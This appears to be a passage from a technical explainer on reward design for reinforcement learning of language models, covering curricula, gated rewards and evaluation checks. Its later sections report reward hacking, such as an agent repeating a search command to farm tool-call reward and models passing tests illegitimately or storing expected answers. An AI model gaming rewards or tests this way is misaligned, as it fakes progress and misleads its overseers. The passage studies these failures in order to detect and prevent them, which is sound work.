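Several methods address the missing first half. *Balancing Reference Guidance* also trains the model to write the prefix. A reverse curriculum shortens the prefix until none is left. *IRIS* (2026), a method for multilingual mathematics, turns a worked solution of *n* steps into *n* − 1 exercises, ranging from finishing a nearly complete solution to answering from the question alone.

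*Depth Before Breadth* (2026) trains language-model agents on tasks with many actions. After working backwards along successful examples, it adds a second stage in which the model writes its own openings, which are gradually lengthened. The model can then practise in situations the examples never reached, including ones its own choices led to.

Qu and colleagues suggest that training with fixed prefixes can help with the first half of a solution, even though those steps are supplied, because the model goes back over its work. When it rechecks or restates the supplied steps, it learns to succeed from situations that are closer to the original problem and that it might also reach unaided.

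They tested this by telling the model to use the prefix silently, without repeating or rephrasing it. The model then solved more problems with the prefix and had a lower pass@32 without it. This is good evidence that success on the practice task can rise while success on the real task falls. Revisiting earlier steps may not be the whole explanation, because the instruction could have changed the model's reasoning in other ways.

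### A task where only the last answer counts

The parity task is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. For 1011, the answer is yes. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so a learner that ignores one digit of a random string is right exactly half the time, the same as a learner that ignores every digit. A reward for the final answer therefore doesn't show whether a learner is nearly right.

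From left to right, the running count of 1s in 1011 is odd, odd, even, odd. A learner can master these running answers one at a time, because each depends only on the previous one and the next digit. The last one is the answer to the whole task, so a learner that gets them all right has solved it exactly.

In the harder version that theorists study, only some positions count and the learner must find out which. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, explain that this is difficult because the parities of any two different sets of positions are uncorrelated on random strings. A guess that misses a single position therefore matches the answers no better than any other wrong guess. If 20 positions out of 100 count, there are about 5 × 10^20 possible sets.

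In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved how much intermediate answers can help. In their version of the parity problem, only half the digits affect the answer. The training data gives the parity of each pair of relevant digits, then of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the final answer. This splits the problem for a 32-digit string with 16 relevant digits into 15 small questions, each with two inputs.

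During training, the network receives the correct earlier answers. At test time, it uses its own, so mistakes can carry over. Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates on the separate questions, measured with correct earlier answers. If the network gets each of the 15 questions wrong 1% of the time, it gets the final answer wrong at most 15% of the time.

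With the intermediate answers, the number of training updates grows polynomially with the length of the string, instead of exponentially as it does without them. The proof of polynomial growth applies to a simple recurrent network, which reads one digit at a time. The proof of exponential growth covers training on the full gradient but not every form of training on small random batches. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) gives a related result for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

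Wies and colleagues also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018. It learned the 32-digit task easily with intermediate answers, but without them it had learned nothing after more than 2 million training steps.

Their most general theorem covers any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Such a calculation breaks down into simple logical operations, and a network can learn the function efficiently if the training data includes the result of each operation. Under standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory, some of these functions cannot be learned efficiently from final answers alone.

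The theorem is less useful to a designer who doesn't know how to solve the task, because someone has to supply the correct intermediate results. In the parity task, those results also reveal which positions count, since the first one depends on only two digits. The theorem doesn't show how to find a decomposition, and it applies to learning from correct examples, not from rewards for the model's own attempts.

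Amani and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They gave a model a 16-digit string and asked it to write, at each position, a digit of its choice and a running parity based on the input digit, the chosen digit and the previous parity. A model that guesses gets each parity right half the time, so it gets the whole sequence right once in 65,536 attempts.

They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,024 examples, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. A completely correct sequence received a reward of 1, and any other sequence with the right number of digits received 0.1. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward stayed at 0.1, so the model had learned only the format. AdaBack solved the task in under 700 steps, while R3, which mixes the exercises in no particular order, had reached only 0.8 after more than 16,000.

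The researchers designed this task to show differences between the methods. Every step in it is the same operation, so learning the last step helps with all the earlier ones. In a proof, however, the first step may need an idea that none of the later steps need.

### Easy examples first

A curriculum can help with parity even without intermediate answers. Cornacchia and Mossel's easy examples are strings with few ones. Suppose again that 20 of 100 positions count, and that one digit in 40 is a one. The answer is then "odd" 69% of the time when a given relevant digit is a one and 31% of the time when it is a zero. An irrelevant digit makes no difference. On ordinary random strings, the answer is "odd" half the time whatever the value of any one digit.

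The easy strings therefore reveal which positions matter. But in their experiments, networks trained only on easy strings still made substantial errors on ordinary strings. Easy strings contain 2.5 ones on average, compared with 50 in ordinary strings, so a network can fit the easy ones perfectly without learning to count. Cornacchia and Mossel prove that training on easy strings and then on ordinary ones solves the problem with a polynomial amount of computation, for any even number of relevant positions. Their proof assumes that the designer can get correct answers for whatever strings the curriculum needs.

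In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) removed that advantage by giving both learners the same mixture of easy and ordinary strings. They prove that in some cases a small network can learn the parity if it sees the easy strings first, while networks that see the strings in random order need more steps, even if they are larger. So the order of the examples can matter as well as the choice of them. Citing the same line of work, Amani and colleagues say that a curriculum helps most when easy examples are rare in the mixture, and that an unordered mixture may be more efficient when they are common.

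Cornacchia and Mossel also constructed a task on which the curriculum fails. The answer depends on one set of positions when a string has few ones and on a completely different set when it has many, so a network trained on easy strings learns the wrong positions for ordinary strings. They prove that every curriculum with a fixed number of stages fails on some task of this kind, at least for standard fully connected networks trained with slightly noisy gradients. They expect that a gradual shift from easy to ordinary strings might work, but have not proved it.

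### The star-graph experiments

Prakash and Buvanesh's graph-search experiments show both outcomes in a language model. A star graph has a centre with several branches. The model receives a shuffled list of connections and must write the path from the centre to the end of a specified branch. A 10-by-10 graph has ten branches, each with ten nodes including the centre. The model can solve it simply by following each branch to its end and returning to the centre if it was the wrong one.

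Prakash and Buvanesh trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and deliberately didn't let it imitate worked solutions. They compared four methods:

- **Dr. GRPO**, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, with a binary reward.
- **VinePPO**, which credits each step with the change in the model's estimated chance of success.
- **Progress rewards**, which add a similar credit for each step but measure it with a second model, the helper.
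- **Best-of-N training**, which rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, to encourage variety.

On 3-by-3 graphs, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time, all four methods worked, and VinePPO needed fewer steps than Dr. GRPO. On 10-by-10 graphs, the success rate stayed at zero with all four, even when Prakash and Buvanesh ran VinePPO and progress rewards for about five times as long as the others in case they were just slower to learn.

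VinePPO's credit for a step is

credit = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

where V is the share of continuations from that point that reach the right answer. This resembles potential-based shaping with the model's own chance of success as the potential. If no continuation succeeds from either point, the credit is 0 − 0 = 0, whether the step was good or bad. Each estimate used only three continuations, so even a point with a 1% chance of success would measure as zero 97% of the time. The supposedly denser reward was as silent as the binary one.

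Prakash and Buvanesh tried two helpers that could often finish the task, which should solve this problem, but the model being trained still solved nothing. Both helpers came from the same family of experiments. One had trained on 5-by-5 graphs and solved about 65% of 10-by-10 graphs, and the other had trained on a mixture of the two sizes and solved about 85%. They gave nonzero credit for roughly 50% and 60% of steps, respectively. The answers from the model being trained often degenerated into repeated words or characters.

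Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too different from the model in training. A step that leads a capable searcher to the answer may be useless to a model that can't follow a branch. The helpers may also have been too strong, since the credit was based on the best of four attempts. If each of a helper's attempts independently succeeds 65% of the time, at least one of four succeeds 98% of the time, so the helper would recover from most bad steps. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

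Best-of-N training failed differently. On 5-by-5 graphs, which Dr. GRPO can solve, the Best-of-N updates against failed answers were so strong that the model started repeating characters. A heavier penalty for moving away from the original model kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

What worked was replacing half the training set with 5-by-5 graphs, with Dr. GRPO and the binary reward unchanged. The model learned the smaller graphs and then the larger ones. Replacing half the set with two other kinds of easy graph did not work:

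| Easy graphs in the mixture | What the model learned | Result on 10-by-10 graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | To follow branches and try others | Solved |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | To try two branches, then answer | Not solved |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | To look up a connection in the list | Not solved |
| All three kinds | All of them, then the hard graphs | Solved |

With either of the unsuccessful mixtures, the training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half of the problems. In a 5-by-2 graph, the destination is next to the centre, so the correct answer consists of the two nodes named in the question, and a model can earn full reward without searching.

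The 2-by-5 graphs require some searching. A model that reliably checked two branches would find the right one in a fifth of the 10-by-10 graphs, so two-thirds of groups of five attempts would contain a success. The reward on the hard half stayed near zero, so the model presumably also made mistakes following the longer branches.

These experiments tested one small model on one artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the results carry over to mathematics or programming. They advise mixing in every available level of difficulty, since it is hard to know in advance which one will help.

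### When easier problems get in the way

Qu and colleagues found the opposite on mathematics problems. They mixed 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but levelled off at a lower success rate than when it trained on the hard problems alone. When they instead mixed in problems that the model solved about 60% of the time, it ended up solving even fewer of the hard ones.

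They attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already produce rewards and holds back progress on the others, because all problems share the same parameters. In a smaller experiment with one hard problem and one easy one, learning sped up slightly when the easy problem was closely related to the hard one, but slowed down a great deal when it was just as easy but unrelated.

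The two studies are compatible if training on easy problems helps only when it develops a skill that the hard ones require. The same search solves every star graph, while two mathematics problems of similar difficulty may have nothing in common. Training on the hard mathematics problems alone also eventually produced successes on about 6% of them, so adding easy problems could disrupt that progress, whereas training on 10-by-10 graphs alone produced no progress to disrupt.

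Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested more directly how much the content matters. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on the game *Manufactoria*, in which a program sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions. In the target family, HAS, a program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

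The model first trained on 350 basic puzzles. It then trained on one of two intermediate families before moving on to HAS:

- **REGEX** (560 puzzles) asks for tapes that match a repeating pattern, such as blue-red-blue one or more times followed by pairs of reds.
- **COMPR** (535 puzzles) treats the colours as binary digits and asks, for instance, whether the number is at least 27.

Four other language models had found the two families about equally difficult. The model mastered HAS almost completely after training on REGEX, but its success rate stayed low after training on COMPR. Sun and colleagues explain that REGEX and HAS both involve finding patterns, while COMPR involves comparing numbers. A program that looks for a sequence must track how much of it has already appeared, and matching a repeating pattern requires similar tracking.

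This result comes from one pair of curricula for one target, and the explanation was proposed afterward. It still shows that a difficulty score isn't enough for choosing practice problems. Sun and colleagues add that a suitable intermediate family doesn't always exist, which is one reason they prefer a warm-up on pass rates.

### How a shortcut survives the harder problems

A model may keep a strategy that works only on the easy cases, and the binary reward may not remove it. For example, a program that finds the second-largest value by sorting the list without removing repeats earns full reward on lists that have none. If the model writes this program more often than the exact one, training also reinforces it more often, so it can crowd out the exact program even though both score the same on those lists.

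Suppose the model wrote the exact program in 1% of its attempts before the curriculum and in 0.1% afterwards. When training moves on to lists with repeats, the share of groups of 16 attempts that contain an exact program has fallen from 15% to 1.6%. In nearly all the other groups, every program fails, so training doesn't make the sort-only program less likely. The curriculum has made the hard problem harder to learn, even though it rewarded only correct answers.

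Adding hard problems to the mixture doesn't prevent this by itself. Half of Prakash and Buvanesh's training problems were 10-by-10 graphs, but the model kept checking only two branches because no other strategy was succeeding on those graphs either. Training on 5-by-5 graphs can remove the habit, because checking two branches finds the destination only 40% of the time there and a model that sometimes checks all five can get more reward. This may be why the mixture of every size worked even though two of its easy sizes led to shortcuts when used alone.

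Useful practice problems therefore have to be hard enough that the shortcut often fails and easy enough that the full method sometimes succeeds. A designer can check the first condition before training by taking the simplest strategy that solves the easy problems and running it on the intermediate ones. The second condition depends on the model, and the designer can check it roughly by sampling a few dozen attempts per problem.

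## Returning to the exact reward: schedules, gates and checks

When no suitable easier problems exist, a designer can keep the hard ones and use partial credit only to get training started. They can stop giving it after a while, or give it only to outputs that meet a strict condition, called a gate.

### A warm-up on the pass rate

Sun and colleagues tried the first approach on HAS, the family of robot-sorting puzzles in their DELTA benchmark. Their model had solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. They trained it on 742 puzzles and kept another 100 for testing. Each training step used 48 puzzles, with 16 programs for each.

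The model made no progress when trained with the binary reward from the start. When trained with the pass rate, it improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with a full-pass rate (the share of programs that pass every test) below 0.01%. Training succeeded when it started with the pass rate and then switched to the binary reward. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then rose suddenly to about 100%.

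The binary reward can still work at a rate of 0.01%. At that rate, about one training step in 13 contains an exact program, so 450 steps would contain about 35 exact programs even if the model didn't improve.

The suddenness may come partly from how rarely the model succeeds at first. The number of updates that reinforce an exact program is roughly proportional to the success rate, and each update raises that rate by a roughly constant percentage, so the rate grows in proportion to its square. Under these simplified assumptions, going from 0.1% to 1% takes ten times as long as going from 1% to 10%. Sun and colleagues describe the rise as the moment the model discovers the key strategy, which could also be true.

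A sudden rise can happen without a warm-up. In another part of DELTA, the model wrote programs that simulate bouncing balls. It could already solve a few of these problems, and training with the binary reward alone produced a similar jump around step 200. On HAS, the warm-up probably helped by making the first successes possible.

It didn't do so for a harder family, PREPEND, where the pass rate rose modestly and levelled off while the full-pass rate stayed at zero throughout. A designer can't easily tell which of the two outcomes to expect, and waiting to find out takes a lot of compute. By Sun and colleagues' figures, 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 high-end GPUs, so the flat stretch on HAS lasted more than a day. Their settings list only one random seed, so it's unclear how much the length of that stretch varies.

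They tried to shorten it in two ways. Adding as many as three earlier successful programs to a puzzle's group made the rise start earlier, but the model took longer to reach its final level. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue also helped the rise start earlier, but made training less stable. The model often kept its wrong program after reading the feedback.

### Why a similar schedule gained nothing on ordinary problems

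Li and colleagues also switched from the pass rate to the binary reward, on ordinary programming problems, and their model performed as well as one trained on the binary reward alone. A warm-up probably matters mainly when the starting model almost never succeeds. Their model could solve many of its training problems, so the binary reward gave it plenty to learn from.

That explanation is incomplete, because their training set also contained problems the model couldn't solve. The model trained with the binary reward still failed 819 of them, and the model trained on the pass rate solved only 45 of those 819. This doesn't directly test a warm-up, though, because the pass-rate run never switched back to the binary reward.

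DELTA has exceptions in both directions. On PREPEND, the model never succeeded and the warm-up didn't help. On REGEX, the pattern-matching family, the model occasionally succeeded from the start, but a 100-step warm-up still made later training faster and steadier than training on the binary reward alone.

Similarity among the hard problems may matter as much as the starting success rate. Much the same strategy solves all the HAS puzzles, so a success on one helps with the others. During the 450 flat steps, the model wrote about 346,000 programs, any of which could have led it to that strategy. In Li and colleagues' run, the 512 steps after the switch allowed only about 150 programs per problem, and a hard problem may need an algorithm that few others use. Sun and colleagues make a similar point about large mixed training sets, where the model rarely returns to any one hard problem.

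A warm-up can help when the success rate is low, but only if partial credit leads to a few exact programs and what the model learns from them applies to other problems. Mixing HAS puzzles into an ordinary training set would test this, because the starting success rate would stay the same while the share of related problems fell.

### Fading the bonus out

A designer can also reduce the extra guidance gradually. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) proposed one such method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. It accepts any advice about which actions are good, even if the advice isn't in the form of a potential.

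The learner keeps two sets of estimates. Q(s, a) is the value of an action under the task's own reward, which the method never changes. A(s, a) is the long-term value of the same action if only the advice counted. The learner usually picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξ A(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each attempt until it reaches zero. Suppose the right action has a true value of 1 and an advice value of 0, while a detour has a true value of 0.4 and an advice value of 1. With the weighted advice added, the detour initially scores 1.4 and the right action scores 1. The detour scores higher until ξ falls to 0.6, which takes about 20 attempts if C is 50.

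After the fade, the learner acts on Q alone. If Q converges to the correct values, the learner ends up with the best policy however bad the advice was. Convergence depends on the underlying learning method, which must keep trying all the actions for long enough, and it doesn't ensure fast learning. In tests on small grids and a pole-balancing task, PIES learned faster than an unassisted learner when the advice was good, and it recovered when the advice was bad. But Behboudian and colleagues chose the fading speed that worked best in each case, which a designer can't do without knowing whether the advice is good. On their smallest grid, it worked best to fade good advice over 50 attempts and bad advice over 5.

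The guarantee also doesn't carry over directly to training with GRPO, which has no separate estimates for the true reward and the advice. A comparable schedule would mix two rewards and lower λ from 1 to 0:

reward = (1 − λ) × binary reward + λ × pass rate

In a group without an exact program, every reward is λ times the pass rate. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels λ, as it does with the small credit for running without an error. Partial credit therefore keeps its full effect in these groups until λ reaches zero. A version of GRPO that skips the division would avoid this.

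The fade works as intended in groups that contain an exact program. In the earlier group with the brute-force program that passed 84% of the tests, adding an exact program still left the brute-force one above the mean. With the mixed reward, the brute-force program drops below the mean once λ is less than about 0.46.

A model also keeps what it learned during the warm-up. It can continue to write brute-force programs after the switch to the binary reward, just as it continues to use a shortcut learned on easy problems when the problems get harder.

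### One broken test sets the reward to zero

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, kept partial credit for the whole of training and put a gate in front of it. Their model worked on real software projects, where it had to add a requested behaviour without breaking existing ones. Each task had hidden tests for the request and a further set of tests for what already worked. The reward is

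reward = (1 if every existing test still passes, otherwise 0) × (fraction of requested checks passed)

The table gives a worked example for a task with 12 requested checks and 100 existing tests. It includes an ordinary pass rate over all 112 for comparison.

| What the model did | Requested checks | Existing tests | Ordinary pass rate | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing | 0 of 12 | 100 of 100 | 0.89 | 0 |
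| Met part of the request | 3 of 12 | 100 of 100 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Met the whole request, broke one thing | 12 of 12 | 99 of 100 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Exact solution | 12 of 12 | 100 of 100 | 1.00 | 1 |

The ordinary pass rate gives 0.89 for doing nothing and almost full marks for a change that breaks something. Under the gated reward, no amount of new functionality makes up for a broken test. The existing tests also can't outweigh the requested checks the way easy tests do in an ordinary pass rate.

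But the gate can reward caution. Suppose a model can either safely meet 3 of the 12 checks or try to meet all 12 and risk breaking something. The safe change earns 0.25, so the full attempt has a higher expected reward only if it leaves everything intact more than a quarter of the time. The gate also doesn't restrict reward to exact solutions, since a change that meets 9 of the 12 checks still earns 0.75.

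Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 of these repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks. The command-line tasks had no existing tests, so they had no gate. The table shows the share of problems the model solved in one attempt on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Problems | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
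| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Half of these intervals include zero, and Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so the two are not independent. Still, the combined gain over the five independent sets of problems is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), which is good evidence that training with partial credit can produce more complete solutions.

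The evidence for the gate itself is much weaker, because Mehta and colleagues report no run without it and none with a binary reward. When they compared the two models' work, they saw that the trained model took more care to preserve existing behaviour, and they link this change to the gate. However, they mostly read cases that only the trained model had solved.

Their own figures suggest that the gate wasn't the main cause of the gains. On DeepSWE, 84% of the untrained model's 83 failed attempts broke no existing tests, which leaves only about 13 that did. The trained model solved 19 more problems, so avoiding broken tests can't explain the whole gain. The model also improved more on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which resembles the ungated training tasks, than on SWE-Bench Pro, which resembles the gated ones.

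Partial credit may have worked well here because the model started close to success. Its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the requested tests. In one failed attempt, it built nearly a whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. Moving the functions would have completed the task, so in cases like this a higher pass rate means the model is closer to the exact solution.

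### An experiment with and without a gate

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind DELTA, did test a gate separately in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to repair software in up to 15 turns. A successful repair earned 10, a patch that failed the tests 0, an empty patch −1, and running out of turns without submitting anything −2. The model could also earn up to 0.4 per turn for correctly formatted and successful tool calls.

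If these rewards add up, 15 turns of successful tool calls with no submission earn 6 − 2 = 4, while an honest attempt that submits a failing patch after eight turns earns only 3.2. A working patch would earn far more than either, but the model almost never produced one.

The gate removed the rewards for tool calls unless the model submitted a patch that changed something. The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three random seeds.

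| Model | Submitted | Changed the code before submitting | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| No gate, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gate, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gate, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

Without the gate, the total reward kept rising while the reward for the repair fell. The model repeated the same search command until it ran out of turns. The gate prevented this collapse but didn't teach the model to repair anything. A patch that fixed nothing could pass the gate, and the share of solved problems didn't change.

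A stricter gate would have closed that loophole. But when Sun, Li and colleagues rewarded tool calls only after a successful repair, the model was slower to learn to submit and edit than with a looser gate. Successful repairs were so few that the model rarely earned this reward, and its training signal stayed almost as sparse as before.

Gates that require a correct result are more useful for improving how a model does a task once it can already succeed at it. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a model to judge long answers with the help of tools, and rewards tool use only when the final judgement is correct. The model searched too much without this gate, and too little when only the judgement was rewarded. But because the gate gives no reward for wrong judgements, it can't help with a problem that the model always gets wrong.

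Such a gate also differs from the anchor Wang and colleagues used, which adds a reward for full success but keeps the credit for failed programs.

### Checks a designer can run

The easiest check is to log the graded reward and the full-pass rate separately. In the ungated repair experiment, the total reward alone would have looked like steady progress. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a reward has several parts, each needs its own curve so the designer can see which one drives the total.

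A flat full-pass rate is harder to interpret, because HAS and PREPEND looked much alike during the warm-up. The number of exact programs is more informative than a percentage rounded to zero. At a rate of 0.01%, about 30 of DELTA's training steps give a 90% chance of seeing at least one success. If many more steps pass without a success, switching to the binary reward will probably achieve nothing.

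Next, someone should read the failures that score highest. The brute-force program passed 84% of its tests, and the one with two misplaced functions passed 88%. The scores alone don't show that the first needed a new algorithm and the second a small edit. Thirty randomly chosen failures are enough for a rough picture. If a tenth of the failures share a shortcut, a sample of 30 will include at least one example 96% of the time.

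Successful attempts also need to be read. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests on a software project examine only its final state, so a model can pass them illegitimately. Designers can remove some shortcuts before training, such as answers left in the project by accident. Others appear only as the model gets better at finding them, so the paper recommends monitoring what the model does along the way as well as the result.

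Held-out tests, which are left out of the reward and run only for evaluation, catch programs that fit the reward's tests too closely. A program that only stores the expected answers to the rewarded tests would fail them. Hiding the reward's tests from the model, as Mehta and colleagues did, is a weaker precaution. It stops the model from copying the answers, but training still reinforces any program that passes. Held-out tests also need to cover cases that the rewarded tests miss. If both sets contain only short lists, neither will expose a program that is too slow for long ones.

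These checks don't show whether partial credit was worth using. To find out, the designer needs a second run with the binary reward and the same amount of computation, including any the first run used for its warm-up. Li and colleagues' runs of equal length are a good example, since stopping them early would have made partial credit look better than it was.

On problems with no initial successes, a fair comparison could also spend the warm-up's computation on extra samples from the original model. A warm-up of 100 steps at DELTA's settings uses 76,800 programs. If the true success rate is 1 in 100,000, there is about a 54% chance that this many samples would include at least one exact program, which the designer could then use for training.

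The final evaluation has to be large enough to tell the two runs apart. Verma describes a comparison whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 examples to 500. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 8 points with 36 examples and about 2 with 500. It also helps to list which problems each model solves, because two models with the same average may solve different ones. Only the list shows whether partial credit led to exact solutions that the binary reward missed.
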